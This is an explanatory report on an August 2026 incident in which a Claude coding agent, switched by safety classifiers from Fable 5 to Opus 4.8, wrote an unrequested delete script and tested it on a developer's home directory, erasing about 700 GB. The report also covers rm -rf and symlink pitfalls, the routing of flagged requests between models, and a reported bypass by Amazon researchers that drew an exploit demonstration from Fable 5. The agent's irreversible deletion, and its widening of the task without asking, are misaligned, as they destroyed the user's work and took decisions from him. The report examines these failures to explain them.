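# The August 2026 deletion of Sebastien Guillemot's home directory by a Claude coding agent

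## What happened and how it is known

In August 2026 a coding agent running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, erased the home directory of the software developer Sebastien Guillemot. Guillemot (2026) described the incident in a thread on X on 26 August. Agents had been filling his disk with temporary files, so he had asked Claude to give each of them a disposable part of the /tmp folder. While doing this, Claude wrote a script that was supposed to be able to delete files only in /tmp, then tested it on his home directory and erased it. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026), put the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work. The unwanted temporary files in /tmp survived, as did the logs of the AI sessions. Guillemot recovered many files but gave up the development environment he had used for years.

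Three Claude models handled the session. Guillemot began with Fable 5. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which automatically flag requests in areas the company considers open to serious misuse, then moved the session to Opus 5 and later to Opus 4.8, which wrote and tested the script. Press reports soon suggested that the weaker model had made the mistake more likely. That is hard to settle because almost everything public about the case is based on one man's account.

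Guillemot works in blockchain software. Midnight, a blockchain project, introduced him on its podcast as co-founder of dcSpark and of Paima Studios, which makes an engine for blockchain games.

### The terms

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code and runs commands on a computer to finish a task. If a test fails, for example, the agent may edit a file, run the test again, read the error message and make another edit, without anyone typing in between. Claude Code is Anthropic's own program for running Claude this way. Guillemot does not name the program he used in his thread, but Claude Code is the most likely candidate because he mentions agents left open in a terminal, the text window where developers usually run it.

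On Linux and similar systems, every user has a home directory, the folder for that user's own files and settings. For a user called anna, it is normally /home/anna. A developer's home directory tends to hold nearly everything of value on the machine, including projects, notes, server passwords and tool settings adjusted over years. The French university laboratory LCPQ allots each user 100 GB and promises nightly backups, according to its help page *Home directory*. Guillemot's home directory was about seven times that size.

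The agent's commands go to a shell, a program that runs text commands. A shell variable is a name that stands for a stored piece of text. The variable HOME stores the path of the home directory, so when a user named anna types `ls $HOME`, the shell replaces `$HOME` with `/home/anna` and then lists the files there. The command therefore acts on whatever the variable holds at that moment, which may not be the value the person or model wrote the command for.

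The /tmp folder is shared storage for temporary files. A program that unpacks an archive might put the contents in /tmp/unpack-81 and never remove them. Guillemot complained that agents left gigabytes of such files behind.

A developer would clear such a folder by typing `rm -rf /tmp/unpack-81`. The command `rm` removes files without sending them to a recycle bin, the letter `r` extends it to a folder and everything inside, and `f` stops it from asking for confirmation. A small mistake in the command can do great damage. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a command from an earlier case, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which the first three items are ordinary project folders and the last, `~/`, is shorthand for the home directory.

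A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder. If /tmp/data is a link to /home/anna/data, a program that opens /tmp/data gets the contents of /home/anna/data. Deleting only the link leaves those contents intact, but a clean-up script that follows the link and deletes the contents destroys files that were never in /tmp. Opus 4.8 raised this danger in Guillemot's session and wrote the delete script to guard against it.

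In the thread, Guillemot used "sandbox" to mean a disposable part of /tmp that he wanted for each agent. Programmers more often use the word for a restriction, enforced by the operating system, on which files a program can change. The folder Guillemot wanted would keep temporary files tidy but would not keep an agent out of the rest of the disk, so his remark that "the sandbox didn't work" does not mean that an operating-system sandbox failed.

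### The three models

Opus 4.8 is the oldest of the three. Anthropic released it on 28 May 2026 and called it "a modest but tangible improvement" on the previous version. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. Its *Claude Opus 4.8* ranks the model 4th of the 189 it tracked at the time of release. The model has since fallen to 21st of 240.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic presented it as the most capable model it had made generally available, with Opus 4.8 second. The US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, eight weeks before Guillemot's thread.

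Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, a month before the deletion became public, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to Fable 5 at half the price. Its best score on CursorBench, a test of coding ability, was within 0.5% of Fable 5's. On Frontier-Bench, another set of software tasks, it scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8.

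Sources differed on which of the top two models was better. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. On launch day, though, Willison (2026) noted in his blog post *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 led the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ahead of Fable 5. Nobody disputes that Opus 4.8 came third. So the first change of model in Guillemot's session may have reduced coding ability only a little, if at all, while the second was a clear step down, to a model that had been among the best in the world three months earlier.

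### The evidence

Guillemot's nine-post thread is the only first-hand account. The last eight posts are all timestamped 3:26 pm UTC, and near the end he praises Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for piecing his files together from fragments on the disk. He evidently wrote the whole thread at once, including the opening post's "It's all gone", when the recovery was already well along. The thread doesn't give a date for the deletion; 26 August is the day he reported it.

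Guillemot was in a good position to know what he asked for, what Fable 5 proposed and which files had vanished. He could probably also see when the model changed, since Anthropic had promised at Fable 5's launch to tell users whenever that happened. His account of why the agent acted as it did is weaker evidence. When he writes that Opus 4.8 targeted the home directory to prove that the script worked, he is presumably relying on text that the agent printed.

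At least one piece of that text is public as an image. Campbell (2026), who reposted the opening post on the social network Mastodon on 30 August, described the attached image as terminal output explaining the mistake. The agent probably wrote that explanation, which would make it a model's own account of an error it had just made. The account may be accurate, but a record of the actual commands would be much better evidence.

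The thread is also inconsistent about which model caused the deletion. It opens with "Fable nuked my entire dev machine", but five posts later Guillemot attributes both the delete script and the test that triggered the deletion to Opus 4.8. The simplest reading is that he had started the session with Fable 5 and used its name for the whole incident, then became more exact as he went into detail. The later posts deserve more weight because they follow the session step by step, while the opening is a headline. By his account, Fable 5 did propose the first clean-up script and begin the review that set off the classifiers.

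The less exact version spread more easily. Campbell reposted only the opening post. An archived copy of the thread shows 51,500 views for the second post and 36,700 for the one that names Opus 4.8 as the script's author. The phrase "entire dev machine" is also inexact. The command Guillemot describes deleted the home directory, which on an ordinary Linux system leaves the operating system in place.

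The most important press report is Bruno Ferreira's article for Tom's Hardware, published on 28 August. It gives the figures of 700 GB and one week's work, which are not in the thread's text, and its headline refers to a "fatal variable collision". Ferreira may have taken these details from Guillemot's screenshots. He marked his guesses as such. Guillemot had written that Fable 5 began an adversarial review, a check for ways a design could fail or be attacked, unprompted. Ferreira suggested that this was "perhaps because" the script permanently deleted data. The headline likewise states only that the change of model "may have contributed".

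Other outlets dropped those hedges when they repeated the story. *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026), published the same day by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, credited Tom's Hardware and repeated Ferreira's guess about the review as fact. It said that Fable 5 could "probably" have caught the error, and its summary for search engines blamed the incident on an automatic "update" of the AI, although the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 was a downgrade. *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* (2026), published by the Hungarian site PCWPlus on 1 September, closely follows Ferreira's article, including the opening remark about agents that take instructions too literally or too creatively. It omits the model switch and calls the home directory the root directory, which on Linux is the top folder containing the entire system.

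Agreement among these outlets therefore adds little, since all three seem to rest on the same thread and two of them on the same article. 24 Канал reports that the agent used a single variable for both the test and the clean-up afterwards, so the clean-up deleted the directory that the test had only been checking. This account of the variable collision is second-hand, and it is more specific than anything in the text of Guillemot's posts.

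| Detail | Where it appears | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran `rm -rf` on the home directory | Guillemot's thread | First-hand |
| Classifiers moved the session to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8 | Guillemot's thread | First-hand; the last step fits Anthropic's description of its products |
| Opus 4.8 wrote the delete script and tested it on HOME | Guillemot's thread | First-hand, though the opening post blames Fable 5 |
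| The loss came to 700 GB and a week's work | Tom's Hardware | Press report; absent from the thread's text |
| Test and clean-up shared a variable | 24 Канал, after Tom's Hardware | Second-hand |
| Guillemot tried to stop the deletion but was too late | 24 Канал, PCWPlus | Second-hand |
| He kept no daily backup | 24 Канал | Second-hand |
| A stronger model might have caught the error | Tom's Hardware, 24 Канал, PCWPlus | Speculation |

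Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about the case, and neither 24 Канал nor PCWPlus carries a comment from the company. Before the incident, Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Opus 5 that requests flagged on that model in Claude Code go to Opus 4.8 by default. This matches the last change of model in Guillemot's account and makes the account more credible, but it doesn't show which request set off the classifiers in his session, or why.

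The evidence that could settle most of this probably still exists. Guillemot wrote that the session logs were among the few things left on his machine, and a complete log would show every command in order and which model issued it. He does not appear to have published the logs, the settings that decided which commands the agent could run without asking him, or a list of the files he lost for good. Anthropic must have held a record of the early part of the session, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect misuse. It then deletes nearly all of that traffic, so its copy was most likely gone by the end of September.

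## How a request to tidy temporary files became a delete script

Other developers' agents were also filling their disks through /tmp. *Task .output files grow unbounded and are never cleaned up*, a fix that a programmer proposed for Claude Code, addresses output files that stay on the disk after the task ends. Users had reported single files of 271 GB to 1 TB. In June 2026, a user of Cursor, a rival coding tool, found 999 GB in a single subfolder of /tmp, according to *Devcontainer /tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*. Guillemot doesn't say which files were filling his disk.

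When Guillemot asked for a disposable folder for each agent, Fable 5 pointed out that if he left an agent open in a terminal for a week, a clean-up could delete files the agent still needed. The model proposed a script that would detect running agents and delay deleting their folders, and Guillemot thought this reasonable.

The warning was sound, because systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux systems, also deletes old temporary files. systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely* explains that files in /tmp are deleted by default after ten days without being read or changed, and warns that this causes trouble for long-running software. Agents can run into this problem because one may sit idle for days and then, when its user types a new request, look for a file it wrote the week before.

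### Why it is hard to tell whether an agent is running

Fable 5's script relied on what Guillemot called "ugly parsing of command line arguments, etc." Linux keeps the command that started each running program, and a script can search those commands for a word such as `claude`. The search also matches a text editor opened with claude-notes.txt, so the folder of an agent that has exited may be kept. It misses an agent started under another name, and that agent loses its files. The command line usually doesn't mention the agent's temporary folder either, so the script needs another way to match agents to folders, which probably accounts for part of the complexity.

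A tidier method uses process IDs, the numbers Linux gives to running programs. An agent could write its number, say 4312, into its folder, and the clean-up could check whether process 4312 still exists. But Linux reuses the numbers, so if the agent crashes and a web browser later becomes process 4312, the clean-up will treat the folder as still in use. The clean-up could also delete a live agent's folder if the agent runs in a container, a walled-off environment with its own numbering, because the agent's number may not match any process outside the container.

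A lock file is a small file that an agent creates when it starts and removes when it finishes. If the agent crashes, it never removes the file, and the folder stays permanently. Linux has a better kind of lock, which the operating system holds on a file or folder and releases when the program ends, even if it crashes. However, these locks are usually only advisory. According to the software security organisation CERT, the operating system does not enforce advisory locks, so a plain `rm -rf` will still delete a locked folder. A background program that the agent started may also inherit the lock and keep it after the agent has ended.

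The last option is to use the command `lsof` to list the programs that have files open in the folder. Most programs close a file almost immediately after writing to it, so an idle agent may have no files open when the check runs and would appear to have stopped running.

The operating system's lock is the best of these, and systemd's cleaner already skips locked folders. Debian's developers had discussed nearly the same problem two years earlier. The developer of mmdebstrap, a tool that builds a Debian system inside a temporary folder, asked how to stop the cleaner from deleting that folder during a build. In *Make /tmp/ a tmpfs and cleanup /var/tmp/ on a timer by default*, McVittie (2024) answered that the tool should lock the folder. The main part of the resulting change, *add flock on temporary directory in /tmp*, adds seven lines.

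A script could list Claude's own sessions even more simply. The newsletter Matins (2026) lists a command that Anthropic added to Claude Code on 20 May, `claude agents --json`, which prints the live sessions in a form that scripts can read. If all of Guillemot's agents ran in Claude Code, his script did not need to parse command lines. Fable 5 came out less than three weeks after the command was added, so its training data may well not have included it.

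Guillemot had reason to tell Fable 5 that the script felt over-complicated, but tidying the temporary files was not a trivial problem. The proposed fix for Claude Code's output files leaves out the clean-up of old sessions because checking whether other sessions are alive "is complex".

### The symbolic-link worry

Guillemot's complaint did not directly lead to a shorter script. Fable 5 began its unrequested adversarial review, which according to Tom's Hardware meant running a new copy of itself to check the work. After the classifiers had moved the session to Opus 4.8, that model warned that a symbolic link could make the clean-up delete data outside /tmp.

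Whether that happens depends on the exact command. Suppose the user anna has an agent whose temporary folder is /tmp/agents/7. The folder contains an ordinary subfolder, `build`, and a symbolic link, `data`, to /home/anna/data.

| Command | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf /tmp/agents/7` | The agent's folder and the link; /home/anna/data survives |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agents/7/data` | Only the link |
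| `rm -rf /tmp/agents/7/data/` | Everything inside /home/anna/data |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agents/7/data/old` | /home/anna/data/old |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agents/7/*/` | `build`, and everything inside /home/anna/data |

The first two commands are safe because `rm` removes a link without touching its target, as O'Reilly's *rm* explains. The third differs from the second only by its final slash. According to a reply to a FreeBSD bug report, the system treats a final slash as if a dot followed it, and `data/.` means the folder the link points to. *rm symlink removes the target* (Milano, 2002) calls this behaviour a little dangerous for scripts. Without the `r` option, `rm` refuses the third command, but clean-up scripts nearly always use that option. In *[PSA] Working with symbolic links*, a user of the Linux system Manjaro describes losing the files in a linked folder this way.

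In the fourth command, the link is in the middle of the path, where Linux always follows it. In the fifth, the shell expands `*/` into the name of every subfolder, with a slash at the end. It counts a link to a folder as a subfolder, so `*/` matches `data` even though the command doesn't name it.

All five paths begin with /tmp/, so a script that checks only the first few characters would accept all of them. A better script first works out where each path leads. The path in the fourth command leads to /home/anna/data/old, so the script rejects it.

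Even then, the path can change between the check and the deletion. Suppose the script confirms that /tmp/agents/7/build/old really is in /tmp. Before it runs `rm`, the agent, which is still running, replaces `build` with a link to /home/anna/project/build. The `rm` command then deletes /home/anna/project/build/old. Programmers call this a race condition and have known about it in /tmp cleaners for decades. *Safe /tmp cleanup* (Troan, 1997) quotes a correspondent who had spotted one in a script that checked whether a name was a directory and then entered it. The security researcher Zalewski (2002) wrote that it is "very difficult to remove a file without risking a potential race".

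Tools built to clean up temporary files take precautions that a quick script is likely to miss. Debian's *tmpreaper* does not follow symbolic links, stays on one file system and stops with an error if it detects a race condition. Stephen Roettger still found a race condition in it, according to *DSA 4365 tmpreaper security update*, a Debian security notice reposted by LinuxBot (2019).

These races mostly matter where a hostile user shares the machine. On one developer's computer, they would cause harm only if an agent accidentally swapped a folder for a link at exactly the wrong moment. The slash and the link in the middle of a path are more likely to cause trouble. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a Claude Code fault on Windows in which removing a worktree, an extra working copy of a project, deleted files outside the worktree if it contained a link to another folder.

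Opus 4.8 was therefore right to raise the subject, but nobody can tell whether Guillemot's clean-up script was actually at risk without seeing it. If the script ended by running `rm -rf` on an agent's whole folder, as in the first row of the table, the danger was absent and the command needed no change.

### Tools that could have done the job

Linux already has several ways to manage temporary files, none of which would have required Guillemot's agents to write deletion code. Age-based cleaning with systemd-tmpfiles, the part of systemd that clears /tmp, comes closest to the script that Fable 5 proposed. Arch Linux's *tmpfiles.d* manual describes a setup that nearly matches the request. An administrator sets a folder's age limit to zero, so that the cleaner empties it on every run, and each program locks its own subfolder immediately after creating it. The cleaner skips locked subfolders.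 When a program ends or crashes, its lock disappears, and the next run removes its files.

For anna, the rule could be a single line, `d /tmp/agents 0700 - - 0`, in her own settings. She would then start each agent with two more:

```
dir=$(mktemp -d /tmp/agents/XXXXXX)
TMPDIR=$dir CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR=$dir flock "$dir" claude
```

The first creates a folder with a random name. The second sets that folder as the location for programs' temporary files and holds a lock on it for as long as Claude runs. TMPDIR is the general setting for this location. Claude Code has had its own, CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR, since January 2026, according to Claude World's *Claude Code v2.1.5 Release Notes* (2026).

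Some files would still end up outside a job's own temporary folder. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's computing cluster can give each job such a folder, and UAB Research Computing's *Temporary Files (/tmp/ Directory)* lists the options that make various programs use it. It also names software that uses /tmp by default with no known workaround, such as the machine-learning library Keras. Files left there would fall under the ordinary ten-day rule.

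But ten days can be far too long. The proposed Claude Code fix mentions a fault that wrote about 2 GB a minute, enough to fill a terabyte in under nine hours. Locks don't help here, because they protect a runaway agent's files too.

A private /tmp works even for programs that ignore TMPDIR. An administrator can give one to a service (a program that systemd runs in the background) by turning on systemd's PrivateTmp setting. The service then uses what looks like the normal /tmp but is really a subfolder of its own, which systemd removes when the service stops. This is very nearly what Guillemot asked for, but he would have had to run each agent as a service, and the agents could no longer have passed files to each other or to his other programs through /tmp.

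Neither method limits how much one agent can write. To set a limit, an administrator can put /tmp, or each agent's part of it, on a temporary file system with a maximum size. Linux keeps such a file system in memory and discards its contents at a restart. Once it is full, every program that needs the space starts to fail. *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, a report on Cursor's user forum, describes how under 3 GB of cached files made shell commands fail with the message "Disk quota exceeded". Another user on the forum had a software build that needed 40 GB. A limit would have protected Guillemot's disk but interrupted some work.

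A private /tmp with a size limit would probably have suited Guillemot best, though the locked folder would have been quicker to set up. Both require Linux with systemd, and he doesn't name his operating system. He also doesn't say whether Fable 5 suggested any of these tools before it wrote its own script.

### Who widened the task

The task involved some deletion from the start, because Guillemot asked for temporary folders. Fable 5 proposed checking for live agents. This made the task bigger, but for a good reason, and Guillemot agreed to it. In his next instruction, he asked for something simpler.

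By his account, the review was the first step he neither requested nor approved, but it was defensible. The clean-up would run repeatedly with nobody watching, so one bad line could keep destroying files, and an engineer who had written such a script would be wise to have a colleague check it. Reviewing code also deletes nothing, and Fable 5 could reasonably have read "over-complicated" as a request to rethink the design.

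But Guillemot had just asked for less code, and a search for faults tends to produce more, since every fault seems to call for a safeguard. Fable 5 could have asked him in one sentence what he preferred, and he might have said that a cruder clean-up would do, or that he would rather restart his agents every few days. The review also led to the change of model, although it is unclear whether Fable 5 could have foreseen that.

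On balance, the review was defensible, but the delete script is harder to justify. Guillemot writes that Opus 4.8 "decided" to write it, and he doesn't mention being asked first. The finding about symbolic links called for a small correction at most, such as removing a slash or using a cleaner that doesn't follow links. Opus 4.8 instead wrote a general tool to take any path, delete it if it was in /tmp and refuse otherwise.

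That introduced a new risk, because a tool meant to refuse dangerous paths has to handle them, and the obvious way to test it is to give it one. A clean-up that deletes only folders it created never has to handle the path of anything valuable.

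## How the session moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

Guillemot wrote that the adversarial review "triggered Fable's safety classifier twice", which moved the session to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. He doesn't quote the notices he saw or say what kind of content triggered the classifier. Anthropic has published fairly detailed rules for such switches, which narrow down what could have happened.

### What the classifiers read

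Fable 5's safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check the model's input and output on every request. A coding session involves far more checks than messages typed by the user, because each time the agent runs a command, its program sends the command's output back to the model in a new request.

The checks cover everything the model reads. The October version of Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, and warns that content the user never typed can cause a block. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the agent opens an old file of notes on breaking into servers, the notes could raise a flag even though the request was harmless.

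Anthropic has revealed only part of how the classifiers work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Opus 5. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and the output. This presumably saves money, since the second model handles only a small share of requests. Fable 5's classifiers may be built the same way.

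The classifiers learn from written rules. For the biology classifier, Anthropic listed what to allow and what to flag, then trained the classifier on examples produced from that list (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The cybersecurity classifiers also have what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which means they flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

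The published categories cover four kinds of content. What happens after a flag depends on the category and the model in use, and some rules have changed since Fable 5 launched in June.

| Category | Examples | Flag on Fable 5 | Flag on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Went to Opus 4.8 at launch, to Opus 5 since 24 July | No fallback |
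| Frontier model development | Infrastructure for training large models, low-level code for AI chips | Went to Opus 4.8 in June, to Opus 5 by December | No such classifier |
| Extraction of reasoning | Requests to write out the model's hidden reasoning | Went to Opus 4.8 in June, blocked outright by December | Blocked outright |

The last column comes from Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which the company has since extended to cover a newer model, Opus 5.5.

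### From a flag to a new model

A classifier can stop a request before the model produces anything or partway through its answer. Developers who connect their own software to Claude then receive an ordinary response marked as a refusal, with a short code for the category, such as `cyber` or `bio`. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this format. A model can also decline a request on its own judgement, which Anthropic treats as a separate event.

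Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps automatically re-run a blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The app shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. Constellation Research quoted the same rule at Fable 5's launch, when Opus 4.8 was the only model that blocked requests were sent to.

When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer on Anthropic's developer interface, the new model continues from the text already written. It does not receive the first model's reasoning for that answer or any command the first model was about to issue. If Claude Code handles interruptions the same way, Opus 4.8 could read the conversation and the scripts in Guillemot's session but not everything Fable 5 had worked out about them.

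The app's model selector then stays on Opus, the weaker model, until the user changes it back, which they can do at any time. The conversation may soon switch to Opus again, because each new request includes the earlier messages and the classifiers recheck them. Editing the flagged message before retrying often helps.

The developer interface has a similar rule, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, the interface can send later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model. Anthropic says this keeps customers from paying for another attempt that the first model would predictably decline.

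This makes sense for a conversation about malware, where every message is likely to raise the same problem. It makes less sense for a coding session, where a flag may concern one short step in a long job. In Guillemot's case, the review set off the classifiers, but the fallback was still in effect when Opus 4.8 wrote the delete script. He could have returned to Fable 5 before then, but he doesn't say whether he noticed the change at the time.

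### The setting that pauses instead

Users can turn off automatic switching with a Claude Code setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on from the first time someone selects Fable 5. When it is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry on the same model or send it unchanged to a weaker one.

If Guillemot was using Claude Code, he must have had the setting on, because his session switched models instead of pausing. With it off, the session would have paused twice for him to decide whether to continue, and he would have learned from the first pause that an unrequested review was under way. He might still have chosen Opus 4.8 both times. The default is convenient for most developers, because they often leave agents to work alone for hours, and an agent that pauses overnight does nothing until morning.

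Software that uses the developer interface works the other way round. It does not switch models unless its author has set up a fallback.

### Reconstructing the two switches

The session must have taken place after the release of Opus 5 on 24 July. Until then, Fable 5 could fall back only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a page on billing for retried requests, now lists both Opus models as permitted targets.

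A cybersecurity flag almost certainly caused the second switch, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Biology questions don't cause a fallback on Opus 5, the model has no classifier for frontier model development, and attempts to extract its reasoning are blocked outright, which leaves offensive cybersecurity as the only remaining trigger. The help page that sets out these rules dates from after the incident, but Anthropic had already described the cybersecurity fallback to Opus 4.8 in its launch post on 24 July.

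The first switch fits the published rules less well. If Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier had flagged the review, the session should have gone directly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sent such requests there on 30 June, and the October help page still lists Opus 4.8 as their destination. In the July launch post, Anthropic moved only biology requests to Opus 5. Read strictly, the rules imply that the biology classifier flagged a script for tidying temporary files.

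That could have happened by mistake, but other explanations are at least as good:

- Claude Code may have tried Opus 5 first for cybersecurity flags too. Anthropic said in July that automatic fallback on the developer interface would use "the best available model by default", which at the time would have meant Opus 5. If Opus 5's own classifier then flagged the same request, Opus 4.8 was next in line.
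- The first flag may have belonged to another category. A review can easily include an instruction to write out one's reasoning in full, and Anthropic blocks some prompts of that kind. Fable 5 still fell back on such requests in October, though the help page doesn't name the model that received them. Frontier model development is a remoter possibility, since the scripts dealt with running AI agents but not with training them.
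- Guillemot may have used other software on the developer interface. Its author can list up to three fallback models in order, and a list with Opus 5 first and Opus 4.8 second would produce exactly the sequence he reported.
- Both flags may have come from Fable 5, as his phrase "Fable's safety classifier twice" literally suggests. That would require part of the work to have returned to Fable 5 after the first switch, which he doesn't mention.

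The first of these explanations is the most likely because it attributes both switches to one cause, and nothing else known about the task points to biology or model training. But it would mean that Claude Code did not follow the routing Anthropic described before and after the incident. The notices in Guillemot's session logs would probably show which explanation is correct.

### Why the review may have looked like an attack

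Press reports gave a simpler explanation. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic's harness, the software around the model, "deemed the script risky enough" to move the session to a weaker model. The script deleted files, so a reader could easily conclude that the deletion caused the switch.

None of Anthropic's four categories covers deleting files. They concern help that a malicious user might get from the model, such as a working exploit or a method for making a pathogen. `rm -rf` mostly endangers the person running it, and it appears in many ordinary build scripts. Guillemot says Opus 4.8 later tried to delete his home directory. He mentions no further flag, although that model has its own safety systems.

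The list of four categories may be incomplete. The June developer documentation allows for refusals with no named category, and the November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds a fifth code, `general_harms`, for other breaches of the usage policy. But nothing Anthropic has published suggests that an ordinary clean-up script would breach that policy.

A cybersecurity flag is easier to explain, though this is inference, since neither Guillemot nor Anthropic has said which classifier fired. An adversarial review asks how someone could make a program misbehave. For a script that cleans up /tmp, a reviewer would naturally ask whether a planted link could redirect the deletion and whether another program could swap a folder at the right moment. Attackers have used both methods against real software. A request such as "find a way to make this script delete files outside its folder"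 reads the same whether it comes from a careful developer or an intruder.

On Opus 5, looking for faults should have been acceptable. The model may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers are meant to stop exploit generation, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security) and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The review might have counted as exploit generation if the agent wrote a demonstration. It could, for example, have created /tmp/agents/7, placed a link in it to one of anna's folders and run the clean-up script to see whether her files survived, which is a sensible test but also a small working exploit.

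Guillemot's order of events leaves some doubt about whether the symbolic links caused the flag. In his thread, Opus 4.8 raises the symbolic-link problem after both switches, so the earlier models may have been examining something else. The flag could also have come from material the agent read, since Guillemot's blockchain projects may well have contained code for handling private keys or notes on past attacks.

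Anthropic expected such mistakes. It told Fable 5 users who do routine cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates", and the developer documentation says harmless security work can trigger the `cyber` category. *Model configuration*, part of the Claude Code manual, lists cybersecurity and biology as the areas where Fable models are most often flagged.

### The stricter classifier of July

Fable 5 became more likely to flag ordinary programming two months before the incident. Export controls took it offline on 12 June after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

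Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8 and several competing models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including much smaller ones, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic said the method had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

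When Anthropic announced the model's return, it acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during coding and debugging. 9to5Google told readers to expect notices of a switch to Opus 4.8 during routine tasks. Sessions like Guillemot's were the most affected. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier, but the large improvement it announced on 7 August, before the incident, applied only to biology.

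### How often sessions are flagged

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but outside testers saw much higher rates. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

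These figures differ because they describe different work. Anthropic's average includes requests for recipes and help with emails. The tests contain a large share of hard technical problems, and Vals AI's figure covers only the two subjects the classifiers were built to detect.

Longer sessions are also more likely to trigger a fallback. If the classifiers flag each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a thousand, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of a fallback and a session of 300 has about 26%. Real requests are not independent, since a flagged passage stays in the conversation, but an agent that runs hundreds of commands still has many more chances to trigger a false alarm than someone asking a few questions.

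Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's. That figure compares the two models and doesn't show what share of requests either one flags. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a separate 85% fall, in Fable 5's biology fallbacks after an update.

Fallbacks can affect test scores too. In Anthropic's own run of Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5, so both models' results may include some of Opus 4.8's work. The launch post gives no figure for how often this happened.

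The 85% estimate also suggests that Guillemot was unlucky. If both of his flags were for cybersecurity, and if Opus 5's classifiers flag only requests that Fable 5's would also flag, Opus 5's would stop only about one in seven of the requests stopped on Fable 5. Either the review contained something that looked quite clearly like an attack, or both flags were false alarms, which would be uncommon.

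### Complaints and Anthropic's reasons

Users had objected to the safeguards from the start. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against helping people develop competing models, and did not tell users when it applied. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then promised that these requests, too, would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, in a post reproduced under Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It also said it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests.

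Complaints about false alarms continued after the switches became visible, because people asking ordinary science questions were still moved to a weaker model. Testers also had to decide whether to count that model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Artificial Analysis counted them, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the design. The first was that Fable 5 could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that such people disguise their requests as legitimate work. The second was that a classifier precise enough to tell disguised requests from legitimate ones takes time to build. Broad classifiers let the company release the model while it worked on better ones. It estimated that waiting for a refined biology classifier would have delayed the release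 by weeks or months.

The second was that a weaker model's answer is better than none. Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Opus 4.8 could answer most legitimate questions but was less useful to an attacker than Fable 5.

The argument is persuasive for a single question. A student who asks about viruses and gets an answer from Opus loses little, and can read the answer before relying on it. With a coding agent, the fallback also gives Opus unfinished work and the ability to run commands. In its published reasons, Anthropic compares the weaker model with a refusal, but leaves out one advantage of a refusal for an agent, which is that it brings a person back to the screen before the work continues. Users could choose this through the pause setting, but they had to find it.

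### Changes since August

Anthropic has changed some of the switching rules since the incident, though automatic switching is still on by default. Anthropic's December help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning no longer fall back to another model. Requests flagged for frontier model development now go to Opus 5, while those flagged for cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

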